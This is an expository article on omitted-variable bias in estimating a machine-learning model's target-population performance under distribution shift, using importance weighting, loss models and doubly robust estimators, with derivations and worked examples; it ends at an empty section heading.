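# Omitted-variable bias when estimating how a machine-learning model will perform on new data

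## Estimating performance on new data that have no labels

Omitted-variable bias is the error in a statistical estimate caused by leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and is related to the included variables. Economists and statisticians know it mainly from regression, where it distorts the estimated effect of one variable on another. A similar error can arise when estimating how well a machine-learning model will perform on new, unlabelled data. The evaluator corrects for recorded differences between the old and new data, but an unrecorded difference can still make the estimate wrong.

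The problem arises wherever true labels arrive late or are expensive to obtain. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a lender learns of a default only months after granting the loan, and that a fraudulent payment may be discovered only through a later chargeback. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give examples of expensive labels: a human has to read a social-media comment to decide whether it is problematic, and a diagnosis can cost much more than a blood-pressure reading. According to Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, the usual check for clinical models is external validation in the target population, but that requires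 outcomes from the new patients. Engineers without labels often monitor the inputs for drift instead, though Leest and colleagues note that such drift correlates only weakly with the actual loss of performance.

### The setting

Take a model *f* that has finished training. The evaluator has labelled cases from a source population, P, and unlabelled cases from a target population, Q, on which someone intends to use the model. A loss, ℓ, scores one prediction against the true label Y. For a classifier it can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so that the average loss is the error rate; for numerical predictions it is often the squared error. Target performance is the average loss over the target population:

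$$L = E_Q[\ell]$$

W stands for the observed features, meaning whatever the evaluator can use to compare the two populations. These may be recorded variables, such as a patient's age, or the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. They may also include variables that *f* ignores, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) explicitly allows. The methods below estimate the loss of a badly specified model as readily as that of a correct one, but the evaluation data must be separate from the data used to train the model.

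The average loss on the source data is easy to compute but may be a poor guide to L. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) call a variable a "prediction error modifier" if a given model's error varies with it. In their illustration, the squared error rises with a single covariate, and high values of that covariate are more common in the target. The source average is therefore too low, even though the relation between covariate and outcome is the same in both populations.

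### What has to stay the same

To carry information from P to Q, something must hold in both. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the expected loss given those features does not:

$$E_P[\ell \mid W] = E_Q[\ell \mid W]$$

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, state the condition for the loss in this way. The biostatistical papers usually make the stronger assumption that the whole distribution of Y given the features is the same in both populations. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that it is not enough for only the average label to be the same. Suppose that for some value of W the label averages 5 in both populations and the model predicts 5. If the labels have variance 1 in the source and 4 in the target, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 4 even though the average label is unchanged.

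A conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the label, or of the loss, given the observed features. The two kinds of shift can occur together, and whether a change counts as one or the other depends on what W contains.

The estimators also need overlap, meaning that every kind of case found in the target can also occur in the source. If the source contains no reviews longer than 500 words, reweighting it cannot show how the model performs on such reviews. With several source studies, each kind of target case need only be possible in at least one of them (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*). An evaluator can in principle test overlap because it concerns only W, which both samples contain. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) warn in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* that this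 test is hard with many features, and that the other condition cannot be tested while the target has no labels.

### Three estimators

**Importance weighting** keeps the source losses but counts each one according to how common that kind of case is in the target. The weight is the density ratio,

$$\alpha_s(W) = \frac{q(W)}{p(W)},$$

where *p* and *q* give the probability (or density) of the features in source and target. The subscript *s*, for "short", marks a quantity that uses W alone. For features that take separate values *w*, the argument for the weights is brief:

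$$E_Q[\ell] = \sum_w q(w)\,E_Q[\ell \mid w] = \sum_w q(w)\,E_P[\ell \mid w] = \sum_w p(w)\,\alpha_s(w)\,E_P[\ell \mid w] = E_P[\alpha_s(W)\,\ell]$$

The first equality sorts the target cases by their features. The next replaces the unknown target loss with the source loss, which is covariate shift, and the one after that divides by *p(w)*, which is where overlap comes in. With *n* labelled source cases, and hats marking estimated quantities, the estimate is

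$$\hat L_{\text{weight}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\alpha_s(W_i)\,\ell_i$$

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the ratio. Estimating two densities and dividing one by the other works badly when W has many components, so Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh recommend a detour through classification. The evaluator pools the two samples, trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and converts its probabilities into odds. With *m* target cases in the pool,

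$$\alpha_s(w) = \frac{n}{m} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{target} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{source} \mid w)}$$

If the samples are the same size and a case has a 75% probability of coming from the target, its weight is 3. A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average, and any error in the ratio carries over into the result. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes the same problem when weighting is used to train a model, where the result may have high variance unless the ratio is estimated accurately enough.

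**A loss model** avoids weights altogether. It estimates

$$g_s(W) = E_P[\ell \mid W],$$

the expected loss of *f* given the features. The evaluator fits it on the source cases, with their losses as the outcome, and then averages its predictions over the target inputs:

$$\hat L_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat g_s(W_j)$$

Here *g* predicts how wrong *f* will be, not the label. For a yes/no label and squared loss, the two tasks are nearly the same, as Morrison and colleagues observe, because the probability of the label determines the expected loss. If the label is 1 with probability 0.5 and *f* predicts 0.2, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The weakness of this approach is that a loss model of the wrong form gives a wrong answer, and the model has the least data to fit in regions where the source has few cases and the target may have many.

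**The doubly robust estimate** starts from the loss model and uses the weighted source data to correct it:

$$\hat L_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat g_s(W_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\alpha_s(W_i)\,\bigl(\ell_i - \hat g_s(W_i)\bigr)$$

The added term is the loss model's average error on the source cases, reweighted to resemble the target. Under covariate shift, and in large samples, what remains of the bias is

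$$E_P\bigl[(\hat\alpha_s - \alpha_s)(g_s - \hat g_s)\bigr]$$

The bias is zero if either the density ratio or the loss model is correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors, so the evaluator can use flexible machine-learning methods that learn each part slowly. Zou and colleagues connect the construction to 1994 work on missing data by Robins and others, because an unlabelled case is a record with one entry missing.

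### When the adjustment works

Suppose a classifier judges whether product reviews are positive. It errs on 10% of short reviews and 30% of long ones in both the source and target data, which differ only in their proportions of short and long reviews.

| Reviews | Error rate | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Long | 30% | 20% | 60% | 3 |

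Of 1,000 source reviews, 800 are short and yield 80 errors, and 200 are long and yield 60, so the source error rate is 14%. Weighting short reviews by 0.5 and long reviews by 3 turns the 80 errors into 40 and the 60 into 180, for a total of 220, or 22%. A loss model that has learned the error rates for short and long reviews gives the same figure, which is the true error rate on the target: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

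The doubly robust estimate is still correct when the loss model is wrong but the weights are right. Suppose the loss model ignores length and predicts 14% for every review, so its average over the target is 8 points too low. Its predictions are 4 points too high on short source reviews and 16 points too low on long ones, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−4) + 0.2 × 3 × 16 = 8 points, and the total is again 22%. If the loss model is right but the weights are useless (all equal to 1, say), the correction is zero and the estimate is still 22%.

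Morrison and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten covariates and 1,000 cases per run. The unadjusted source loss was 12% too low on average. The weighting estimate was biased when the density-ratio model had the wrong form, and the loss-model estimate was biased when the loss model had the wrong form. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased as long as one of the two models was right, but all three estimates were biased when both models were wrong.

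They then applied the estimators to a model that predicts lung-cancer diagnosis within six years. The labelled data came from 25,825 participants in a large American screening trial. The target was the national population eligible for the same screening, represented by 189 respondents to a health survey that does not follow people up. Trial participants were more educated and less ethnically diverse than the target population. The weighting estimator put the Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, at 0.052, and the other two put it at 0.049. All three estimates were substantially above the unadjusted figure. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about the statistical modelling, but it is no evidence that covariate shift holds, because all three estimators assume it and would be wrong together if it failed. An additional analysis split the trial data artificially into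 source and target, so the true target loss was available. The adjusted estimates came close to it, but the split satisfied covariate shift by construction.

Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When they changed the population by oversampling less active users, weighting missed the true score by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then imitated a broken data pipeline by setting the activity records of a random half of the users to zero. This violated the assumption that the recorded features relate to the outcome in the same way in the labelled and new data. Weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. In the labelled data, users with zero recorded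 activity really were inactive and likely to leave, but many of the new zeros belonged to people who were still listening. Weighting therefore counted the inactive labelled users too heavily. Real activity still influenced who left, but the recorded features no longer contained it for users whose records had been set to zero.

### Omitted variables in linear regression

The classical version of this trouble concerns a slope. Suppose that

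$$y = 2x + 3u$$

and that *u* tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of *x*. An analyst who records both variables and regresses *y* on them recovers the slope of 2 for *x*. Another analyst has no record of *u* and regresses *y* on *x* alone. To see what comes out, write *u* = 0.5*x* + *r*, where *r* is the part of *u* unrelated to *x*, and substitute:

$$y = 2x + 3(0.5x + r) = 3.5x + 3r$$

The slope is now 3.5. The extra 1.5 is the influence of *u*, which the regression has credited to *x*.

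Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, call the regression without the unobserved variables short and the one with them long, and in those terms the general rule is

short slope = long slope + (effect of *u* on *y*) × (slope of *u* on *x*).

Peng Ding's textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), proves the rule and notes that statisticians call it Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, though Cochran credited Fisher. Because the bias is a product, it disappears if *u* has no effect on *y* or is unrelated to *x*. Leaving out a variable that strongly affects the outcome therefore causes no bias if that variable is unrelated to *x*.

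For predicting *y* from *x* in the population that supplied the data, 3.5 is the better slope because *u* is correlated with *x* there. It is the wrong slope for estimating the effect of *x* with *u* held fixed, or for predicting *y* in a population where *u* and *x* are related differently.

Estimating target performance involves a move of that last kind. The density ratio α_s and the loss model g_s are short quantities, computed from W. Their long counterparts, α and g, would also use the omitted variable U. Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the comparison of short and long quantities from linear models to a class of averages that includes the effects of covariate shifts, and Lin and colleagues applied it to the evaluation of language models. If U affects the losses and its distribution among cases with the same W differs between the two populations, the estimated target loss can be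 wrong even when α_s and g_s are estimated perfectly.

Every adjusted figure above depends on the assumption that the observed features capture every relevant difference between the populations. For a language model, Lin and colleagues explain, this means that the source and target don't differ systematically in anything the text's numerical representation leaves out, whether in the text itself or outside it, such as who wrote or labelled it. For the product reviews, this means that length is the only thing that both changed and affected the errors.

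## How an omitted variable biases the estimate, and when it does not

When the observed features omit a relevant variable, an exact formula from Chernozhukov and colleagues gives the resulting error. The formula shows which omitted variables bias the estimate and in which direction.

### Long and short versions of target performance

Let U stand for whatever the evaluator would have to add to W for covariate shift to hold. It may be one variable or many. Once U is included, the expected loss is the same function in both populations:

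$$g(W,U) = E_P[\ell \mid W,U] = E_Q[\ell \mid W,U]$$

The long density ratio compares the populations on both sets of variables:

$$\alpha(W,U) = \frac{q(W,U)}{p(W,U)}$$

An evaluator who could see U would recover the true target performance, by the same argument that justified the weights earlier:

$$L = E_Q[g(W,U)] = E_P[\alpha\, g]$$

The actual evaluator has only the short quantities, g_s and α_s, and arrives at

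$$L_s = E_Q[g_s(W)] = E_P[\alpha_s\, g_s]$$

All three estimators approach L_s as the samples grow, if they estimate the short quantities correctly. The loss model averages g_s over the target, which is the first expression. Importance weighting computes E_P[α_s ℓ], which equals the second expression because source cases with the same W share one weight and have an average loss of g_s. The correction term in the doubly robust estimate averages to zero because g_s is the average source loss at each value of W. So neither collecting more data nor switching estimators removes the difference between L and L_s.

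### Deriving the bias

The derivation rests on the fact that each short quantity is the source average of its long counterpart among cases with the same W. For the loss this is ordinary averaging in two stages: g_s(w) is the average of g(w,u) over the values of U that occur with w in the source. For the density ratio it takes one line. Split each joint probability into the probability of w and the probability of u given w:

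$$E_P[\alpha \mid W=w] = \sum_u p(u \mid w)\,\frac{q(w)\,q(u \mid w)}{p(w)\,p(u \mid w)} = \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\sum_u q(u \mid w) = \alpha_s(w)$$

The factor p(u | w) cancels, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1. The cancellation requires overlap in U as well as in W. Any value of U that occurs with a given W in the target must also be possible with that W in the source.

Now multiply out the product of the two differences:

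$$E_P[(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)] = E_P[g\alpha] - E_P[g\,\alpha_s] - E_P[g_s\,\alpha] + E_P[g_s\,\alpha_s]$$

In the term E_P[g α_s], the factor α_s depends on W alone. Averaging g within each value of W therefore turns the term into E_P[g_s α_s]. The same step turns E_P[g_s α] into E_P[g_s α_s]. After cancellation, what is left on the right is E_P[gα] − E_P[g_s α_s], which is L − L_s:

$$L - L_s = E_P\bigl[(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)\bigr]$$

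g − g_s is how much worse the model does on a case than predicted from W alone. α − α_s is how much more weight the case should get than it would based on W alone. Both factors average zero in the source, so the expression is their covariance. If it is positive, the true loss is higher than the estimate.

The earlier formula for the remaining bias of the doubly robust estimate has the same structure, with a product of the statistical errors in the estimated density ratio and the estimated loss model. Here the short quantities replace the estimates and the long ones replace the truth. An omitted variable therefore causes bias only if it makes both the loss model and the density ratio wrong.

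The formula applies to averages, such as an error rate or a mean squared error. The F1 score is a ratio computed from several averages (the rates of true positives, false positives and false negatives), so the formula applies to each average but not directly to the score.

### Getting the sign right

The published versions of this result disagree about its sign. Writing θ for the quantity of interest, the 2021 workshop version of *Long Story Short* and the working paper that Chernozhukov and colleagues released in July 2022 state

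$$\theta_s - \theta = E[(g_s-g)(\alpha_s-\alpha)]$$

Reversing both differences on the right leaves their product unchanged, but reversing the difference on the left flips its sign. The statement therefore has the opposite sign from the one derived above. The proofs in the working paper's appendix derive θ − θ_s, and the theorem in the latest version, forthcoming in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, uses the same order.

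The regression from the previous section provides an independent check. The long slope was 2 and the short slope 3.5, so long minus short should be −1.5. In that problem α and α_s are the weights that turn outcomes into a slope. With variables centred at zero, the short weight is x / Var(x). The long weight is x̃ / Var(x̃), where x̃ is the part of x unrelated to u. The difference between the long and short regressions is

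$$g - g_s = (2x+3u) - 3.5x = 3(u-0.5x)$$

This is unrelated to x, so its product with the short weight averages zero. In the product with the long weight, the u term also averages zero, and the x term contributes 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, which is correct.

The sign error does not affect bounds on the size of the bias, because these bounds ignore the bias's direction. But it would make an overly optimistic estimate look too pessimistic.

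### A worked example

In another version of the product-review example, all the reviews are the same length, so W takes a single value and α_s is 1. Some reviews are sarcastic (U = 1) and the rest are plain (U = 0), but nobody has recorded which. The classifier errs on 10% of plain reviews and 40% of sarcastic ones in both populations. Sarcastic reviews make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target.

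The evaluator's estimate is the source error rate, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The true error rate on the target is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%.

| Reviews | Error rate (g) | g − g_s, in points | Share of source | Share of target | Long ratio (α) | α − α_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | −6 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sarcastic | 40% | +24 | 20% | 60% | 3 | +2 |

Averaging the product over the source gives

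$$0.8 \times (-6)(-0.5) + 0.2 \times 24 \times 2 = 2.4 + 9.6 = 12 \text{ points},$$

which is exactly what the estimate missed. Both rows push in the same direction: plain reviews are easier than average and rarer in the target, while sarcastic ones are harder and more common there.

When U has only two values there is a shorter route. Sarcasm raises the error rate by 30 points, and its share is 40 points higher in the target, so the bias is 30 × 0.4 = 12 points. This has the same form as the classical rule for regression, in which the bias was the effect of *u* on *y* times the slope of *u* on *x*. If W takes several values, the evaluator's error is the average of these products over the target:

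$$L - L_s = \sum_w q(w)\,\bigl[g(w,1)-g(w,0)\bigr]\,\bigl[Q(U{=}1 \mid w)-P(U{=}1 \mid w)\bigr]$$

### When the bias vanishes

Omitting U biases the estimate only if three conditions hold. Among cases with the same W, U must affect the loss, and the distribution of U must differ between the two populations. The cases on which the model does worse must also be, on balance, either more common or rarer in the target population.

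Omitting a variable does not bias the estimate if the variable has no effect on the loss. Suppose the classifier errs on 16% of sarcastic reviews and 16% of plain ones. The estimate is then right however common sarcasm becomes, even if sarcasm strongly affects the label. For example, a sarcastic review full of praise is usually negative.

**No difference in distribution.** Suppose the error rates are again 10% on other reviews and 40% on sarcastic ones, but sarcastic reviews make up 20% of both populations. The classifier still does much worse on sarcastic reviews, and the evaluator still cannot see this. The estimate of 16% is nevertheless correct, because sarcastic reviews are as common in the source data as in the target population.

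The distribution of U given W must be the same in the source and the target. The overall distribution of U can change without causing bias if W accounts for the change. Suppose that 10% of short reviews and 50% of long ones are sarcastic in both populations, with the earlier mix of lengths (80% short in the source and 40% short in the target). The overall share of sarcastic reviews rises from 18% to 34%. The classifier errs on 13% of short reviews and 25% of long ones, so adjusting for length, without measuring sarcasm, gives an estimate of 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 25% = 20.2%. This equals the true error rate, calculated directly from the share of sarcastic reviews as 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 40% = 20.2%.

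U can bias the estimate even if it is uncorrelated with W. An omitted variable biases the slopes of a regression only if it is correlated with the included variables, but that rule does not carry over to U and W. Suppose instead that sarcasm is unrelated to length, making up 20% of both short and long reviews in the source and 60% of both in the target. The estimate is 12 points too low at either length, and reweighting by length does not reduce the error. The counterpart of *x* here is the population a case comes from. U biases the estimate through its relation to the population among cases with the same W, whether or not it is related to W.

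The difference can also come from the way the source cases got their labels. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. Suppose half the applicants in both source and target have unstable incomes, which loan officers notice but do not record. If they approve 80% of the stable applicants and 20% of the unstable ones, only 20% of the labelled cases are unstable. If the error rates are again 10% for stable applicants and 40% for unstable ones, the estimate is 16% and the truth is 25%, even though the two populations of applicants are identical. The formula still works if P describes the labelled cases rather than all the source applicants. Ulichney and Coston correct for selection by assuming that,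 among source cases with the same recorded features, the outcome is unrelated to whether anyone observes it. They note that this assumption cannot be tested directly from the data. It would fail in the bank example because the loan officers' decisions depend on income stability, which they do not record.

**Effects that cancel.** Suppose the reviews are of toys and books, and the evaluator knows which is which. The share of toy reviews that are sarcastic rises from 20% in the source to 60% in the target, as before, while the share for book reviews falls from 60% to 20%. The error rates are still 10% for plain reviews and 40% for sarcastic ones.

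| Reviews | Share of target | Estimated error | True error | Truth minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 50% | 16% | 28% | +12 points |
| Books | 50% | 28% | 16% | −12 points |
| All | 100% | 22% | 22% | 0 |

The overall estimate is right even though U affects the loss and its distribution has shifted in both groups. But it is right only for this mix of products. If toys made up 75% of the target, the estimate would be 19% and the truth 25%. Even with the current mix, the separate estimates for the two products are both wrong.

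When U has more than two values, the effects can cancel even within one group. Suppose U is the writer's fluency, and the error rates are 30% for low, 20% for medium and 10% for high fluency. These writers make up 20%, 60% and 20% of the source, and 40%, 20% and 40% of the target. The average error is 20% in both, because the extra low-fluency writers in the target are balanced by an equal share of extra high-fluency writers. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme example for the effect of a treatment. U follows a standard normal distribution, the treatment equals U², and U itself is added to the outcome. U then explains all the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome, but omitting it causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated.

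It is hard to say how much cancellation to expect. In a remark on "natural" confounding, Chernozhukov and colleagues imagine K independent omitted variables whose influences on g and α are drawn at random. The squared correlation between the two differences, g − g_s and α − α_s, then averages 1/K, so the correlation is 1 or −1 with one variable, and its square averages 0.1 with ten. As variables are added, the typical bias grows roughly with the square root of K, while the worst possible bias grows with K itself. They conclude that there seems to be no good formal way to choose a natural level of confounding, since the answer depends on K. Random draws are also a strong assumption for model evaluation, because the cases a model handles badly may be the ones that were rare in its training data.

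**Values of U missing from the source.** All these examples satisfy overlap in U. Suppose instead that the source contains no sarcastic reviews at all, while 60% of the target is sarcastic. The estimate is 10%, the truth is 28%, and the error is 18 points. The covariance formula wrongly gives zero, because g equals g_s for every source case. The long density ratio is 0.4 for plain reviews and infinite for sarcastic ones, so its source average is no longer α_s. A more basic expression survives:

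$$L - L_s = E_Q\bigl[E_Q[\ell \mid W] - E_P[\ell \mid W]\bigr]$$

The error is the average change in expected loss among cases with the same W. This result requires overlap only in W, so it can apply even when labelling guidelines change and every source label follows the old rules while every target label follows the new ones.

### A regression example

For numerical predictions, an omitted variable can shift in its average, in its spread, or in both. Suppose

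$$Y = \beta X + 2U + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to X and U. Y could be the price of a house in some suitable unit, X its floor area and U the quality of its finish. The evaluator observes only X, so W = X. In the source, U has mean 0 and variance 1 at every value of X.

A model trained on enough source data to predict Y from X will learn βX, because 2U averages zero. Its error on a house is 2U + ε. If U has mean *m* and variance *v* given X, the expected squared error is

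$$E[(2U+\varepsilon)^2] = 4E[U^2] + 1 = 4(m^2+v) + 1$$

In the source, this is 5 at every floor area. Reweighting a constant doesn't change it, so the adjusted estimate is also 5, however much the target's floor areas differ from the source's.

| U given X in the target | Estimated squared error | True squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean 1.5, variance 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Mean −1.5, variance 1 | 5 | 14 |
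| Mean 0, variance 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean 0.5, variance 0.75 | 5 | 5 |

If the target houses are better finished, with a mean finish of 1.5, the model underprices them by 3 on average and the squared error rises by 9. If they are worse finished by the same amount, the model overprices them by 3 on average and the squared error again rises by 9. If they all belong to one new development with a nearly uniform finish, the variance falls to 0.25 and the model does better than on the source. In the last row, the mean and the variance both change, but the increase in error from the change in mean exactly offsets the decrease from the lower variance.

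The covariance formula gives the same answers. The long loss is 4U² + 1, so g − g_s = 4(U² − 1), which is largest for houses with an unusually good or bad finish. When U is normal and its mean moves to 1.5, the target gives extra weight to well-finished houses. Their large errors outweigh the smaller ones near the old average, and the covariance is 9. When only the variance falls, the target gives extra weight to houses with U near 0, where the model's errors are smallest, and the covariance is −3.

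### Why the estimate is often too optimistic

In this example, any change in the mean of U makes the estimate too optimistic, unless the spread of U also shrinks enough to offset it. A model fitted to the source accounts for the average effect of U there, so its errors average zero. When the mean of U shifts in either direction, the errors no longer average zero, which adds to the squared error.

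A similar tendency can arise in classification. Models often learn less about types of cases that were rare in their training data. If the source resembles the training data and the target contains more of those rare cases, α and g are high for the same cases. The covariance is then positive, so the true loss is higher than the estimate.

Neither argument holds for every model or every shift. If sarcastic reviews make up 60% of the source and 20% of the target, the estimate is 28% and the true value is 16%. The direction of the bias can also reverse when the labelled source cases come from a different population than the training data. If the house-price model is trained on houses where U averages 1.5, it predicts βX + 3. Its squared error is 14 on source houses, where U has mean 0 and variance 1, but 5 on target houses, where U has mean 1.5. The shift between source and target is the same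 as in the table's second row, but the estimate is now too pessimistic by 9.

Lin and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1's results on competition mathematics problems to estimate how well it would do on altered versions. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic both when the alterations changed the logic of a problem and when they changed only surface details such as the numbers, though less so for surface changes. These two cases confirm that the bias can be optimistic in practice. They provide little evidence of how often it is, because both involve the same model and source problems, and earlier work had already shown that language models do worse on the altered versions.

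## Where omitted variables come from, and why unlabelled data do not reveal them

An evaluator needs U to use the covariance formula, but one who had U would adjust for it instead. People often know how a variable came to be missing, which helps because unlabelled data can make up for some kinds of omission but not others.

### How a variable goes missing

A variable is often omitted because nobody recorded it. Lin and colleagues note that texts usually come without information about the people who wrote or labelled them. One of their test cases is EmoBank, a collection of sentences that annotators rated for how positive they sound, with a separate score for how positive the writer meant to be. Lin and colleagues used sentences with high intended positivity as the source and sentences with low intended positivity as the target, with the annotator's impression as the label. Intention and impression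 are correlated but not identical, so two sentences can read alike and still differ in the variable that separates source from target.

Tables of records also omit a variable whenever the form has no column for it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says conditional shift is common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes of both the features and the label). In computer vision, by contrast, people label images consistently, so the shift is mostly in the images.

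A variable can also be present in the text but missing from its numerical representation. A reader can usually tell that a review is sarcastic, but a count of its positive and negative words does not capture the sarcasm. Whether sarcasm is an omitted variable therefore depends on the encoder the evaluator uses for the adjustment, which may not be the model being evaluated.

A crude encoder also makes the populations look more alike than they are. The short density ratio α_s is the source average of the long ratio α among cases with the same W, and averaging reduces spread:

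$$E_P[\alpha_s^2] \le E_P[\alpha^2]$$

Both ratios average 1 over the source, so a mean square of 1 means that no difference between the populations is visible. In the earlier example of sarcastic reviews, the long ratio was 0.5 for plain reviews and 3 for sarcastic ones, so the mean square is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2. An encoder that misses sarcasm gives a mean square of exactly 1. Lin and colleagues saw this in their mathematics test. For the problems with altered logic, the mean square was close to 1 for most of the weaker encoders and much larger for GPT-4.1.

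A value near 1 can therefore mean that the populations are alike or that the encoder is too crude to distinguish them. A stronger encoder helps, but it cannot recover information missing from the text. It also makes the weights vary more, because the more finely W describes each case, the fewer source cases resemble any given target case.

### Variables that one population records less often

Hospitals, banks and websites also differ in how completely they record the same thing. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider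 added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though the patients had not changed. Zhou and colleagues use the term "missingness shift" for a change in the pattern of missing data while the underlying population stays the same.

Suppose that 80% of patients at both the source and target hospitals are vaccinated, and that 1% of vaccinated and 10% of unvaccinated patients become severely ill. A model predicts mild illness for everyone, so its error rate at both hospitals is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. The source hospital has recorded a random half of its vaccinations, while the target hospital has recorded all of them.

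| Record | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate, source | Error rate, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 40% | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing recorded | 60% | 20% | 4% | 10% |

Among patients without a vaccination record, two thirds of those in the source are vaccinated, but none of those in the target are. Reweighting the source by vaccination record gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%. The unadjusted figure of 2.8% was correct, so the adjustment introduced an error. The same thing happened when Leest and colleagues set half of the activity records to zero.

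Flagging each missing entry would solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such flags, missingness shift becomes ordinary covariate shift if entries go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded variables. In the example, the flags would separate patients of unknown status from those known to be unvaccinated. The target contains nobody of unknown status, so the evaluator would give more weight to patients of known status and arrive at 2.8%.

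Without flags for missing entries, the shift is neither covariate shift nor just a change in the mix of labels. The rate of missing entries can't be identified either, because a column with 25% ones may come from a population with 25% and perfect records, or from one with 50% and half the entries lost. The ratio between the two hospitals' recording rates (here 80% to 40%) can be identified, but only if the underlying population is assumed to be the same. Zhou and colleagues use that ratio to adapt a predictor to the target, which worked on synthetic data. They also moved linear models that predict death within 48 hours between two real hospitals. Whichever hospital the model came from, both of their adjustments ranked patients by risk less accurately than no adjustment. They note that the two hospitals probably differed in more than record-keeping.

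Gaps in a record are often not random. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider a diagnostic model that relies heavily on one test and is then used in a hospital where doctors seldom order it. If doctors decide whether to order the test from age and medical history, and the record holds both, the only other variable needed is a flag for the missing test. If they also consider how ill the patient looks, untested patients in the two hospitals differ in a way the record doesn't show, and the doctor's impression is an omitted variable.

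### What the omitted variable acts on

Whether adjustment can work also depends on what U affects. Let X be the full input, such as the whole text; W may keep only part of the information in X. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the four arrangements below. In the other, U affects only the label. In all four, the distribution of U differs between source and target.

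| Arrangement | What changes | What stays the same | Does adjusting for the full input remove the bias? | Does adjusting for a lossy representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U → X → Y | Inputs | Labels given the input | Yes | Only if what it loses is harmless |
| U → Y ← X | Labels given the input | Inputs | No | No |
| U → Y → X | Mix of labels, and with it the inputs | Inputs given the label | Only if the input determines the label | Only if the representation determines the label |
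| U → X and U → Y | Possibly all of these | Inputs and labels given U | In general, only if the input determines U | In general, only if the representation determines U |

When U affects only the input, omitted-variable bias can come only from information the encoder discards. Reviewers may start using irony more often, for example, but a given text still has the same label. The discarded information causes bias only if it meets the three conditions in the previous section.

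The second arrangement does not change the distribution of inputs. Suppose a forum adopts a stricter definition of hate speech while its users keep writing as before. The density ratio is 1 for every comment under any encoder, so every adjusted estimate equals the old error rate.

The third arrangement is called label shift. Take a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains praise, as 90% of positive and 30% of negative reviews do. Half of the source reviews are positive, so 60% contain praise and the error rate is 20%. In the target, 84% contain praise. In the source, 25% of reviews with praise are negative and 12.5% of those without it are positive, so an evaluator who adjusts for the input estimates the target error rate as 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%. But if the only change is that 90% of target reviews are positive, the true error rate falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% =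 12%, so the adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

Unlabelled data can help here if the evaluator knows that this is label shift. The share π of positive reviews must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, so π = 0.9. Weighting source reviews by label instead of by input then gives the correct 12%. This works even with a lossy representation, as long as the representation differs on average between positive and negative reviews.

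In the last arrangement, U is a confounder. For example, some reviewers may have received the product free, which makes them write more warmly and give more stars. If the text mentions the gift, adjusting for the full text may be enough. If it does not, identical reviews can have different average ratings in the two populations. Reddy and colleagues, who find hidden confounding common in tabular benchmarks, note that the only stable relationship here is conditional on U, so nobody can see it in the observed data.

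### Two targets that look the same

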